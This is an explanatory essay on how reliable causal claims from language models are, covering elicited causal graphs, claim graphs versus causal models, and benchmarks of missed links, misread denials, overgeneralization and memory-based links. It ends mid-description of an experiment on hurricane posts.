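# How reliable are causal claims that language models extract from text when there are no data to test them?

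## What it means to extract a causal claim from text

In natural language processing, causality extraction means finding statements in a text that one thing causes another, and storing each as a cause, a relation and an effect. Early programs searched for cue words such as "because" and "leads to"; later ones used neural networks trained on sentences labelled by hand. Large language models can do the same job with little or no special training. They can also produce causal statements without a source text, based on what they learned in training.

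In *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, Mahadevan (2025) used a language model to assemble an explanation for the decline of the Indus Valley Civilization, whose cities flourished along the river about 5,000 years ago. One step in that explanation is the statement "reduced rainfall, decreases, Indus river discharge". The statement is plausible, but the decline happened once, and nobody can rerun it with more rain to see whether the cities survive.

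### From a sentence to a graph

Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, divide extraction into three steps. A program detects whether a passage contains causal information, marks the phrases that may name a cause or an effect, and then decides what relation the writer claims between each pair of phrases. Building a graph also requires merging different wordings of the same thing and joining the links.

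Suppose an archaeologist writes, "As the monsoon weakened, less water came down the Indus." The sentence contains no causal verb, and "as" can mean "because" or merely "while". People who label such sentences for training data use tests, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) lists five: whether the reader can ask a "why" question about the effect, whether the cause comes first, whether the effect would be less likely without the cause, whether swapping cause and effect spoils the sentence, and whether it can be rephrased as "X causes Y". The monsoon sentence passes all five, but mostly because the reader already knows that rain feeds rivers, so even a careful human reader relies on background knowledge.

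Annotators can also disagree about how the tests apply. If a politician starts a smear campaign "because of the upcoming election", the stated cause comes after the campaign starts, which the second test forbids. Zadrozny puts agreement between annotators who use these tests at only about 30 to 50 per cent. Hagen and colleagues used a stricter guideline and got better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance).

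How a program marks the cause and effect phrases affects the meaning of the claim it extracts. A link needs a direction (which phrase is the cause) and a polarity (the sign of the effect). "Reduced rainfall decreases discharge" and "rainfall increases discharge" describe the same dependence. If a program trims "reduced rainfall" to "rainfall" but keeps the verb "decreases", it reverses the claim. *CSQL* (Mahadevan, 2026), a system that turns documents into a database of causal links, stores polarity as increase, decrease or unknown, and records a bare "causes" as unknown.

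A statement that A does not cause B, such as "Reduced rainfall did not lower the river", is a counterclaim. It differs from a causal claim with a negative sign, which states that A reduces B. Most datasets for training extraction programs have no way to mark counterclaims.

The next step is to merge different wordings for the same variable. One writer may use "weak monsoon", another "rainfall deficit" and a third "drought". Mahadevan prints six statements from the Indus run that seem to form one story, from a warming Pacific through failing rains to abandoned settlements, but no two of them share a phrase. The first ends in "monsoon rainfall" and the second begins with "reduced rainfall"; the second ends in "Indus river discharge" and the third begins with "lower discharge". His system treats every distinct string as a separate variable, so these statements connect only if someone decides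 that the phrases refer to the same quantity. In the biology graph from the same system, the largest connected piece held 153 of 36,720 variables. Mahadevan attributes the fragmentation to subfields such as genetics and botany, though unmerged wordings probably explain a good part of it.

Merging phrases too freely can also change what a claim means. Hagen, Allein and Potthast (2026), in *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality*, built a graph from the titles of science posts on Reddit. They give the example of a study finding that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy. Dropping "in infancy" to match the phrase with others about eating peanuts makes the claim nonsense. They also had a language model rewrite phrases so that each would make sense on its own. The model changed one title about dogs that learn to sniff urine for cancer into one about dogs that learn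 to sniff out explosives. When people compared the rewrites with the original wording for 50 phrases, the untouched phrases scored 0.82 on faithfulness to the original meaning and the rewrites scored 0.04.

Joining is the easiest step for a computer and the one with the least support in any text. If one author claims that rain fed the river and another claims that the river carried trade, the program can join the two claims and conclude that drought reduced trade, even if neither author wrote that. CSQL scores such a chain by adding the scores of its two links, which makes the chain look stronger than either link, although it cannot be more certain than the weaker one.

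### Extraction and elicitation

The discussion so far assumes that claims are extracted from a document, but the Indus statement came from a language model's training. Mahadevan's system, DEMOCRITUS, works by elicitation, which means it prompts a language model for causal claims instead of giving it a text to read. The user supplies starting topics, and the model lists subtopics, then subtopics of those, up to a set depth. For each topic, the model writes causal questions and then short causal statements. A parser splits the statements into triples of subject, relation and object, and two further modules arrange the triples on a map and store them.

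The extracted claims depend partly on the prompts. In the economics example, Mahadevan asks the model for three statements of the form "X causes Y" or "X leads to Y" on each topic, without giving it the option to answer that nobody knows. For the Indus run, the starting topics included the monsoon, "Indus river discharge, river droughts, streamflow anomalies" and a 164-year drought with a 13 per cent drop in rainfall. The input therefore already contained both the cause and the effect in the example link.

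The method scales easily. In one run over nine domains, the system extracted 54,514 distinct concepts and 57,390 relations from 90,016 generated statements. Mahadevan acknowledges that nobody has checked the links against numerical data or experiments, and he calls the graphs "hypothesis spaces" and "narrative maps". He warns that some triples will be false and that the mapping step may still arrange them neatly, "giving them an appearance of coherence". He describes the archaeology portion as inherently speculative.

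He writes that the system lets researchers see which mechanisms recur across sources. This claim deserves more doubt than he gives it, because an elicited graph has no sources in that sense, and a link that appears forty times has come from the same model each time.

In practice, systems can mix the two methods. CSQL picks out the topics in a document, has a language model expand them, and generates claims about the wider subject. From a *Washington Post* article on the origins of upright walking, it built a database of 501 concepts and 65 links. Some of those links may restate the journalist's claims and others may be the model's additions, but the database files all of them under the article. If a system attributes a link to a text that does not assert it, the link is unsupported, even if it is true. Such a link is often called a hallucinated edge. *PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) presents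 a later system as the successor to DEMOCRITUS. This system moves back towards extraction by retrieving papers and attaching to each claim a pointer to the passage behind it.

### Claim graphs and causal models

However the links arise, the result is a graph of boxes and arrows that looks misleadingly like the diagrams statisticians and epidemiologists draw. Hagen, Allein and Potthast compare the two kinds of graph, and the differences are roughly as follows.

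| | Claim graph | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Claims, each with its source | Assumed causal relationships in some system |
| Meaning of an arrow from A to B | A particular source claims that A causes B, or that it does not | A directly causes B, according to the model |
| Contradictions and loops | Both may occur | One consistent structure; in the most common type, no loops |
| Effect of an intervention | Undefined | Follows from the model's equations |

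A common type of causal graph is the directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has no loops. A structural causal model also gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its causes. These equations can be used to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

A claim graph can accurately record both one author's claim that "drought emptied the cities" and another's that "drought did not empty the cities". A causal model must either include an arrow from drought to the emptying of the cities or leave it out. Hagen and colleagues therefore warn that treating claims as the arrows of a single DAG "adds assumptions not established by the sources".

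CSQL offers a counterfactual query that is easy to mistake for a causal intervention. The query deletes every arrow leading out of a concept and reports which consequences vanish. An intervention in a causal model instead cuts the arrows leading *into* the variable, because the experimenter now sets its value, and follows the arrows leading out to see what changes. Deleting the arrows out of "rainfall" returns a list of everything that somebody, or some model, has connected to rainfall. That list can be useful, but it doesn't estimate what more rain would have done. Mahadevan himself writes in the PROMETHEUS paper that interventions on a text-derived graph are not automatically identified causal effects.

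### Scoring a graph

Researchers usually judge a model's links against a reference graph, a published or expert-made graph that they treat as correct. A small invented example is enough to show how this works. Take four variables: rainfall, river discharge, river trade and the harvest. Suppose the experts draw three arrows:

- rainfall → discharge
- discharge → trade
- rainfall → harvest (assume the fields live on rain and not on river water)

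Rainfall is a direct cause of discharge because no other variable in the graph lies between them. It is an indirect cause of trade because it acts through discharge. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables someone chose to include. Without discharge in the graph, rainfall would be a direct cause of trade. Discharge and harvest don't affect each other, but they rise and fall together because both depend on rainfall, which is an example of confounding.

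Now a language model reports four links: rainfall → discharge, discharge → trade, rainfall → trade and discharge → harvest. The first two match the reference graph. Precision, the share of reported links that are correct, is 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall, the share of correct links that the model reported, is 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

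Of the two errors, only discharge → harvest is a real mistake, because it treats a confounded pair as cause and effect. Rainfall → trade is true in the ordinary sense, since drought does hurt trade in this example, and it counts as wrong only because the experts drew just the direct causes. If the model took it from a book whose author wrote that poor rains ruined the river merchants, it was also a faithful extraction.

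Some systems also attach a confidence to each link. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 in 100 of the links that a well-calibrated system marks at 80 per cent are correct.

For their Reddit pipeline, Hagen, Allein and Potthast report an F1 of 85 to 87 per cent for detecting causal passages, 70 to 73 per cent for marking the phrases, and 89 to 97 per cent for deciding the relation when the program receives correctly marked phrases. They tested each step separately, so the figures cannot be multiplied to give a score for the whole pipeline, though later steps cannot recover a passage missed at the first. Every test compared the program's output with human labels on sentences, so even a perfect score would show only that the program agreed with the annotators, not that any of the sentences were true.

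### Does the source say it, and is it so?

We therefore need to ask separately whether the cited text asserts that A causes B, a property called source support, and whether A does cause B. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) draws a related distinction between "semantic causality", the causal relations that a text expresses or implies, and questions about what an action would cause.

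Whether a text states a causal claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Many web pages state that sugar makes children hyperactive, so a program that extracts this link from them has read them correctly, even though controlled studies, as Hagen and colleagues point out, have refuted it. In the Indus example, *River drought forcing of the Harappan metamorphosis* (Solanki, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports in one sentence of its abstract that long river drought "coincided with regional rainfall deficits". That sentence does not state that reduced rainfall decreases discharge, so it should not be cited for that claim, even if the hydrology is sound. For an elicited link, the question of whether the text states the claim does not arise until someone finds a source.

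The bare triple also doesn't show whether the claim is general or particular. Zhao and colleagues distinguish general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as smoking having caused one patient's cancer. "Reduced rainfall decreases Indus river discharge" could be a general rule about rivers or a claim about what happened in certain centuries. The general rule is close to certain, but explaining the cities' decline requires the particular claim, along with several others about trade, farming and migration.

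A reader can answer the first question from the text, but people normally use data to answer the second. In an experiment, the researcher changes A in some cases, leaves it alone in others and compares B, so that confounders don't systematically affect the comparison. Without an experiment, researchers can compare many cases in which A happened to vary and adjust for the shared causes they have measured, but several causal structures may still fit the data equally well. For example, the chain rainfall → discharge → trade and its reverse both imply that rainfall and trade vary together, and that they are unrelated among years with equal discharge. The data alone cannot distinguish the two chains, but the knowledge that trade does not cause rain can. Hagen and colleagues think mined claims are valuable because they supply this kind of background knowledge for people to test.

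The Indus case offers very little of this. Solanki and colleagues note that site-specific records of the ancient climate are scarce, and they work with climate archives, simulations and a hydrological model. In the PROMETHEUS paper, Mahadevan returns to the example using their published figure data. For one of the four droughts, he finds rainfall of about 313 millimetres, against an earlier average of 347, and river discharge averaging 8.49 per cent below normal across 18 stations. He then reports that discharge would have recovered by 8.49 points if the rain had been restored.

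That last number is the published shortfall with its sign reversed, and this assumes that normal rain restores normal flow. Mahadevan acknowledges that he has not reproduced the full simulation. The discharge figures come from a model that computes river flow from rainfall and other weather inputs. They help estimate the size of the effect, but they are not an independent test of whether rain drives the river's flow.

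This is the easy link because it rests on physics. No such equation connects scarce water to people leaving. There is also no second Indus civilization with steadier rains to compare with the first, and no measured series for conflict, disease or shifting trade routes. Solanki and colleagues write only that reduced water "may have led to" dispersal, alongside social and economic pressures.

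## How models misread causal statements

A program that records Solanki and colleagues' hedged sentence about dispersal as "reduced water → dispersal" keeps the cause, effect and direction but drops the "may have". Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the sentence, so reading errors are fairly easy to study. Researchers have looked at five kinds: models miss causal claims, read denials as assertions, turn associations into causes, mistake the order of events for cause and effect, and omit the conditions on which a claim depends.

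### Missing links and the wrong level of detail

Causal links that a model omits are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in its output. For example, a study of rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains calls land and climate "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production" and therefore uses sunshine, rainfall and arable land to represent a county's natural capital. Its diagram has an arrow from each of the three to total grain output. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, noted rainfall while working through the paper but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph. It kept arable land but drew two arrows that are not in the study's diagram, one from arable land to cash crops instead of grain and one between flexible loans and cash crops.

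*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate ReCITE, a benchmark built from 292 published papers. Each paper contains a causal loop diagram, in which researchers draw variables and the arrows between them, usually with feedback loops. Students copied the diagrams into lists of arrows. Language models then removed the figures, the appendices and any explicit description of the diagram from each paper, and the models under test had to rebuild the diagram from the remaining text. The average paper runs to about 40,000 characters, and its diagram has 25 variables and 37 links. The models under test got no worked examples, but they did get the correct number of variables, because the same text could support a sound graph with 5 variables or 50.

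The headline result depends on the scoring method. A model may write "farm earnings" where the authors wrote "farmers' income", which simple string matching would miss, so Saklad and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, as the judge. For precision, the judge compares each reported link with both the authors' diagram and the text of the paper, and keeps the better score. A link missing from the diagram can therefore count as correct if the text supports it. For recall, the judge checks only how well the model's graph captures each link in the diagram, with more weight on the central ones. Other judge models ranked the outputs similarly, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.91, but an expert might still disagree with them.

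Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.535. Its links had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of only 0.305, so most of what it reported was defensible and most of what the authors drew was missing. Five of the ten models give the range:

| Model | Overall F1 | Link precision | Link recall | Links with some textual support | Links matching the authors' diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 88.2% | 33.2% |
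| GPT 5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 85.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 | 90.1% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.460 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 82.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 | 66.5% | 17.1% |

The others were Gemini 3 Flash, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2, QwQ 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All ten came out between July 2024 and December 2025, so the scores are for models that newer ones have since replaced. Among the ten, larger models and reasoning models did better, which suggests that current models would score higher, but it's unclear by how much.

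Even the overall F1 of 0.535 overstates performance on links, because it also counts variables, which are easier to find. Calculated from the link figures alone, F1 is about 0.45. Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter count that gives no credit for support from the text and weights all links equally. On that count, the best F1 for links is 0.297.

Saklad and colleagues then reran the test, supplying the correct names of all the variables so that a computer could score the links without a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.551, barely above its earlier 0.535, and the two weakest models got worse (Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 0.386 to 0.332). They conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning rather than finding the variables.

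The scores of 0.535 and 0.551 are not directly comparable, because the first includes credit for variables and for links that appear only in the text, while the second counts only links that match the diagram. The closest fair comparison for 0.551 is the strict score of 0.297, which suggests that supplying the variable names nearly doubles the result. The two scoring methods still differ, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a good part of what looks like poor causal reading may be disagreement about which variables to include in the diagram.

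People disagree about this too. Saklad and colleagues gave the Qinba paper to an economist, who found all three drivers but connected them to total household income, skipping grain output and the county's GDP. The researchers accept this as a valid choice of a broader level, which it surely is, but those links would count as errors in a strict comparison with the diagram. One economist reading one paper is also too small a sample to give a human score to compare with 0.535.

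Models do much better when a paper discusses its variables openly. On average, 87.7 per cent of the variables in a paper's diagram appear somewhere in the text, at least indirectly. Every model's F1 was about half as high on the papers where this share was lowest as on those where it was highest. Paper length and feedback loops made little difference. Some of the lost recall does not come from misreading. If a diagram includes a variable that the text never mentions, a model could supply it only by guessing, so a benchmark of this kind penalises models that don't guess.

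The last two columns of the table differ because many links that the text supports are not in the authors' diagram. For a diagram of 37 links, going by the averages, Claude Opus 4.5 would report roughly 30, of which about 26 would have some support in the text and about 10 would match the diagram. The other 16 or so supported links mostly come from the rest of the paper, because authors make causal claims in their introduction, literature review and discussion but draw only the ones that belong in their causal model. A language model may also report an indirect link where the authors drew two direct ones, or use a broader variable than they did.

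For collecting every causal claim in a set of documents, the relevant measure is textual support. About one in eight links from Claude Opus 4.5 can be expected to have none, compared with one in three from Llama 3.1 8B. For learning how the authors think their system works, the relevant measure is the match with the diagram, and a reader should expect to miss most of the answer. Neither figure measures whether the links are true, since the diagram only records what the authors assume.

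The support figure is also less reliable than it appears. Saklad and colleagues summarise it as roughly 85 to 90 per cent, but only four of the ten models reach 85 per cent. The count includes links that the judge considered merely implied and a "graph only" category, which seems out of place in a measure of support from the text.

### Denials read as assertions

The sentence "Not a single person was left stranded by the strike" contains a plausible cause and effect. A program that links them outputs "strike → stranded people", which the writer denied. In a claim graph, this error omits the counterclaim and counts the sentence as support for the link. An archaeologist who spends a chapter arguing that drought did not empty the cities could be listed as a source for the claim that it did.

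The strike sentence comes from the Concausal News Corpus, which Hagen and colleagues built to find out what happens when training data have no label for counterclaims. They took an existing collection of sentences from political news and rewrote about half of the causal ones by hand so that each denied the causal link. Two annotators then relabelled all the sentences and found further denials that were already in the original collection. After a first round, they discussed the unclear cases and added rules to their instructions, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.69 to 0.74. The published part of the corpus has 892 causal claims, 910 denials and 1,613 sentences that are neither.

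After training on the original collection, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, labelled 50 of 105 denials as causal claims. It gave the same label to 63 of 80 genuine causal claims, so it could only weakly tell the two apart. After training on the new corpus, with a separate label for denials, it mistook only 3 of the 105 for causal claims and labelled 99 correctly. The original errors came mostly from missing labels and were easy to fix.

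RoBERTa did worse on the denials that Hagen and colleagues had made from sentences in its training data, misclassifying 492 of 803 as causal. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to label the original sentences as causal and kept labeling them that way after their meaning had changed.

These results don't transfer directly to large language models, which weren't trained on this collection in this way, but there is a hint that they have trouble too. Hagen and colleagues first tried using language models for the rewriting, but gave up because the models changed too much, overlooked some causal statements, or wrote that A prevents B when the task was to write that A does not cause B. This was informal prompting that tested writing rather than reading, so it gives no error rate.

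Many denials of causation don't contain the word "not". Hagen and colleagues list phrases such as "A was done in vain to achieve B", "B happened despite A" and "A happened only after B". They also count "there is no evidence that A causes B" as a counterclaim. That is reasonable in a field with plenty of data, because someone has probably looked for the evidence. But in archaeology the phrase may mean only that the evidence has not survived, so grouping it with flat denials in a graph introduces a small reading error.

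Models can learn this mistake from some training data. Under the guidelines for PolitiCause, a collection of political texts, annotators should mark sentences like "The policy did not improve the situation" as causal. This treats a policy that had no effect as one that caused things not to improve.

The rewritten sentences can be unnatural. One describes workers who went on strike "despite demanding a minimum pay", which no journalist would write. Hagen and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model has to use the sentence itself and cannot rely on background information about strikes. But the result of 3 errors in 105 comes from partly artificial text, and a historian's hedged, three-paragraph rebuttal is likely to be harder to interpret correctly.

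### Associations hardened into causes

Suppose a report notes that labour costs fell by 15 per cent on average at firms using AI. The firms that adopt AI may be larger, or may belong to industries where costs were falling anyway. The report has not ruled this out, so it does not support the link "AI adoption → lower labour costs", even though that link is easy to infer.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, used this and five similar scenarios to test whether models are cautious when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion. Each scenario came in two versions with the same statistics: an academic request to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and a practical request for advice on what managers should do, in a form they could use at a meeting. Four models answered each version of each scenario ten times, and a judge model scored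 the 480 answers from 0 to 3. An answer that asserted the cause outright got 0, and one with only a vague reservation got 1. To count as cautious, an answer needed at least a 2, which required naming a specific problem such as confounding or reverse causation.

| Model | Cautious answers, academic version | Cautious answers, practical version | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
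| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the caution in the practical version came from one scenario, which asked "How should we judge this?" The other five scenarios asked for help proposing or explaining a decision, and only 1 in 200 of the answers to them was cautious. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each practical answer with a single sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This restored most of the caution, as the last column shows.

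The models can evidently spot a confounder but often don't mention it unless asked. There is some reason to doubt the size of the gap, however. The academic version and the request to reconsider both contain the phrase "causal relationships", which is close to naming the criterion the judge scored. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models under test, although its scores agreed well with Okumura's on a sample of 50 answers (a kappa of 0.79). Caution was also the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra sentence would make models doubt a causal claim they should believe.

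Okumura tested advice, not extraction. But a prompt that asks for statements of the form "X causes Y", like those in Mahadevan's DEMOCRITUS, resembles the practical version in one way, since both presuppose that there are causes to report. This probably affects how many hedges the model keeps.

*PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measures extraction itself more directly. Annotators marked causal relations in 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts. Only 13 per cent of the passages contained one, even though all came from a search for the word "causality". The best general-purpose model using only a prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, identified causal passages with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.64. Out of 1,000 passages, it would flag about 280, and annotators would find a causal relation in only about 84 of those. PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained on half the collection,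 reached a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.75.

The precision figure covers every kind of false positive, including but not limited to associations misread as causal claims. The labels are also debatable. Before settling their disputes, the annotators agreed on 90 per cent of passages, but their kappa was only 0.48, because two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. One passage reports that sexual victimization "significantly increased the likelihood of a diagnosis of psychosis" and suggests that trauma "may" play a role. The annotators labelled this as a causal relation, but many epidemiologists would call it an association described in causal language, so the human labels contain some of the error they are meant to detect.

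Models can also see a cause where a text spells out that there is none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios as lists of patients, each of whom took or did not take a remedy and then did or did not recover. In every scenario the remedy made no difference. For instance, if 40 of 100 patients recover with a pill and 40 of 100 recover without it, then

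P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

and the right rating for the pill's effectiveness is 0 out of 100. GPT-4o-Mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o-Mini never once answered 0. Invented diseases and drugs got ratings at least as high as real ones, so the models were not simply recalling that paracetamol works. These are old models, and they may avoid the ends of any scale, which would raise the averages here. Carro and colleagues also had no human volunteers for comparison, and people are known to make the same mistake.

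Models also make this error when they explain data in their own words. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined model-written explanations of personal sensor data and reports that they went too far mainly by making unsupported causal claims and expressing excessive confidence. Prompts that limited interpretation reduced the unsupported causal claims more reliably than the excessive confidence.

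Checking whether a model has stated a claim more strongly than its source requires comparing the two texts. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, points out that labelling claims true or false misses subtle changes to a finding as it passes from a paper to the press. He proposes matching two texts that discuss the same finding, then measuring what changed between them. The same method works for comparing an extracted causal link with its source sentence, and it doesn't require judging whether, for example, AI really cuts labour costs.

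### Order mistaken for cause

In the passage "The river shrank. Within a century the traders had gone," the writer states a sequence of events but not a cause, though they may hope readers will infer one. A model that outputs "river shrinking → traders leaving" has treated the earlier event as the cause of the later one.

Two studies from 2024 tested models on short, mostly artificial texts. Joshi and colleagues, as summarised by Carro and colleagues, found that models inferred causal relations from information about time and place but failed with counterfactual cues. An example of such a cue is "the traders would have left even if the river had stayed full", which ought to rule out the river's fall as the reason they left. Yamin and colleagues had models reconstruct chains of up to 20 events from brief stories. The models relied on the order in which events were told and did worse when a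 story gave the effect before its cause.

The more recent ReCITE results are more reassuring for academic prose. When a model's link matched one in the authors' diagram, it rarely pointed the wrong way. Saklad and colleagues report that about 1 per cent of matching links or less were reversed, but their figures are consistent only if that is a share of all reported links. As a share of matching links, reversals come to between 2 and 5 per cent, which is still low.

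This doesn't refute the older criticism of the models. A count of reversed links covers only pairs that the researchers had linked, and the writer may never have linked the river and the traders. Researchers who publish causal diagrams also argue for their links, whereas historians and witnesses to a disaster often just tell what happened next.

### Lost scope

Shortening the Reddit graph's claim that "eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy" to "eating peanuts → less peanut allergy" makes it both inaccurate and dangerous, because someone who already has the allergy could act on it.

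The evidence behind the full sentence is unusually good. According to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, researchers in the United Kingdom randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months to eat peanut products at least three times a week or to avoid them until the age of five. By then, 17.2 per cent of the avoiders had a peanut allergy, against 3.2 per cent of the eaters. All the infants were at high risk because they had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, as *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* explains. The researchers left out 76 children whose skin tests suggested they would react to peanut. The shortened link therefore also covers children whom the trial excluded for their safety.

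A reading error has turned a well-supported claim into a false one. But it isn't obvious how much of a claim's scope a program should keep. "In infancy" and "not yet allergic" clearly matter. The infants also lived in Britain and ate about 6 grams of peanut protein a week, and a link that included every such detail would never match another link in the graph. Even the original sentence is broader than the trial, since it does not mention that the infants were at high risk.

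*CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave out the condition under which a causal relation holds. It adds that condition as a fourth part to the usual triple of cause, relation and effect. One example is a finding that having two or more births lowered the risk of breast cancer "only among BRCA1 mutation carriers". Without the condition, the finding becomes a claim about all women.

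In a test on 200 papers about the genetics of prostate cancer, models had to extract all four parts of each relation. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the first three parts correctly for 34 per cent of the relations and all four for 25 per cent, so it lost or garbled the condition in more than a quarter of the relations it otherwise got right. That share ranged from 19 to 38 per cent across the five general-purpose models tested without extra training. It was 6 per cent or less on artificial paragraphs written from templates, which is a good reason to distrust tests on tidy text. These models had an explicit slot for the condition, which systems that store plain triples lack.

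A second test asks whether models notice when a condition changes. Anuyah and colleagues take a claim that a text supports and alter it by removing the condition, swapping it for another or contradicting it. The model then has to label the new version as supported, not supported or lacking enough evidence. Their overgeneralization rate is

altered claims labelled "supported" / all altered claims

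In tests, models often correctly accepted the original claim but failed when its condition was removed or changed. Small models trained in the relevant field were best at recognizing the conditions under which a claim applied, and general-purpose instruction-following models often did worse. A high accuracy score could hide these failures because it also includes the easier items.

Some language models also overgeneralize when they summarize scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether statements about a certain number of people had turned into statements about a whole category, past-tense results into present-tense facts, or findings into recommendations. Such broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts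 and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. In a separate comparison on full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

Some of these changes are mild. "The drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain" differ only in tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader version was warranted. But "A causes B" is a present-tense statement about whole categories, so every finding put into a plain causal triple undergoes the first two changes, whichever model extracts it. If the system reads only abstracts, the claim may also be too strong before it is extracted. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026)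 found that abstracts made stronger claims than discussion sections in many fields.

Models may write broad summaries because they rate broad statements as more convincing than people do, but this explanation is a conjecture. In the surveys reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions and sweeping statements higher than both laypeople and experts did.

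In the summary experiment, the number of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80 when the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies. But the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, than at 0.7.

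## Links that come from the model's memory and not from the text

Besides misreading a sentence, a model can return a causal link that no sentence in the document supports, because it learned in training to associate that cause with that effect.

A language model's answers draw on the text in the prompt and on the numerical weights set during training. Researchers call the information in those weights parametric knowledge, or more loosely the model's memory. Both the prompt and the memory can contribute to every word, and nothing in the output shows which one mattered. If someone gives a model an excavation report and asks for causal links, "drought → abandoned cities" may come from page 12 of the report or from a hundred magazine articles about lost civilisations in its training data.

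In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether the document in its prompt is about Paris or Ottawa. They asked four open models where they got their answers, and changed the models' internal state between the answer and this follow-up question. Replacing the stored version of the document never changed what the models said about their source, but replacing the stored state of the question and answer with one from a run that used a different kind of document changed it every time.

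The reply therefore depends on traces left from answering, which makes it better than a guess made afterwards, but it doesn't prove where the answer came from. When the document named Paris, the researchers expected the model to credit the document, and they analysed only runs that gave the expected reply. The model could have answered from memory in some of those runs too.

### Posts about two hurricanes

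The clearest demonstration with causal links comes from *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether models can identify what is causing damage during a disaster from people's online posts, using Hurricanes Irma and Harvey as test cases.

The reference graph for each storm was a general diagram of how storms lead to damage, reduced to the arrows that the official post-event report explicitly supported. Two researchers with expertise in disaster response reviewed the graphs. Three models then extracted links from 9,824 posts about Irma and 10,662 about Harvey, in ten runs each. The prompt named the hurricane, listed the permitted variables and asked for causal relations that the posts stated or reasonably implied. GPT-5.5 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, had only the posts, while Grok 4.3 could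 also search social media.

On Irma, Grok 4.3's links had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.57, compared with 0.64 and 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and 0.21 and 0.20 for Mistral-7B. The models ranked the same on Harvey, where Grok 4.3 had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.44, GPT-5.5 had 0.66 and 0.37, and Mistral-7B had 0.36 and 0.20. When Grok 4.3 used the same posts as GPT-5.5, its recall on Irma fell to 0.43, so its higher recall there probably came from the search.

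Jeong and colleagues report higher F1 scores: 0.75 and 0.71 for Grok 4.3 on the two storms, 0.71 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5, and 0.46 and 0.52 for Mistral-7B. Like ReCITE's overall scores, these count variables as well as links, and here the prompt listed the variables. For links alone, GPT-5.5's F1 works out to about 0.53 on Irma and 0.47 on Harvey.

All three models easily beat randomly drawn graphs, whose links had precision and recall below 0.10. But a model that ignored the posts and relied on what it had already learned about hurricanes would also beat a random graph, so the result isn't good evidence for Jeong and colleagues' claim that the models benefit from understanding the posts.

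In their next experiment, they addressed this problem by switching off external search and giving the models 677 posts from the Irma collection and 799 from the Harvey collection that contained no relevant information about the disaster. The correct output was no links.

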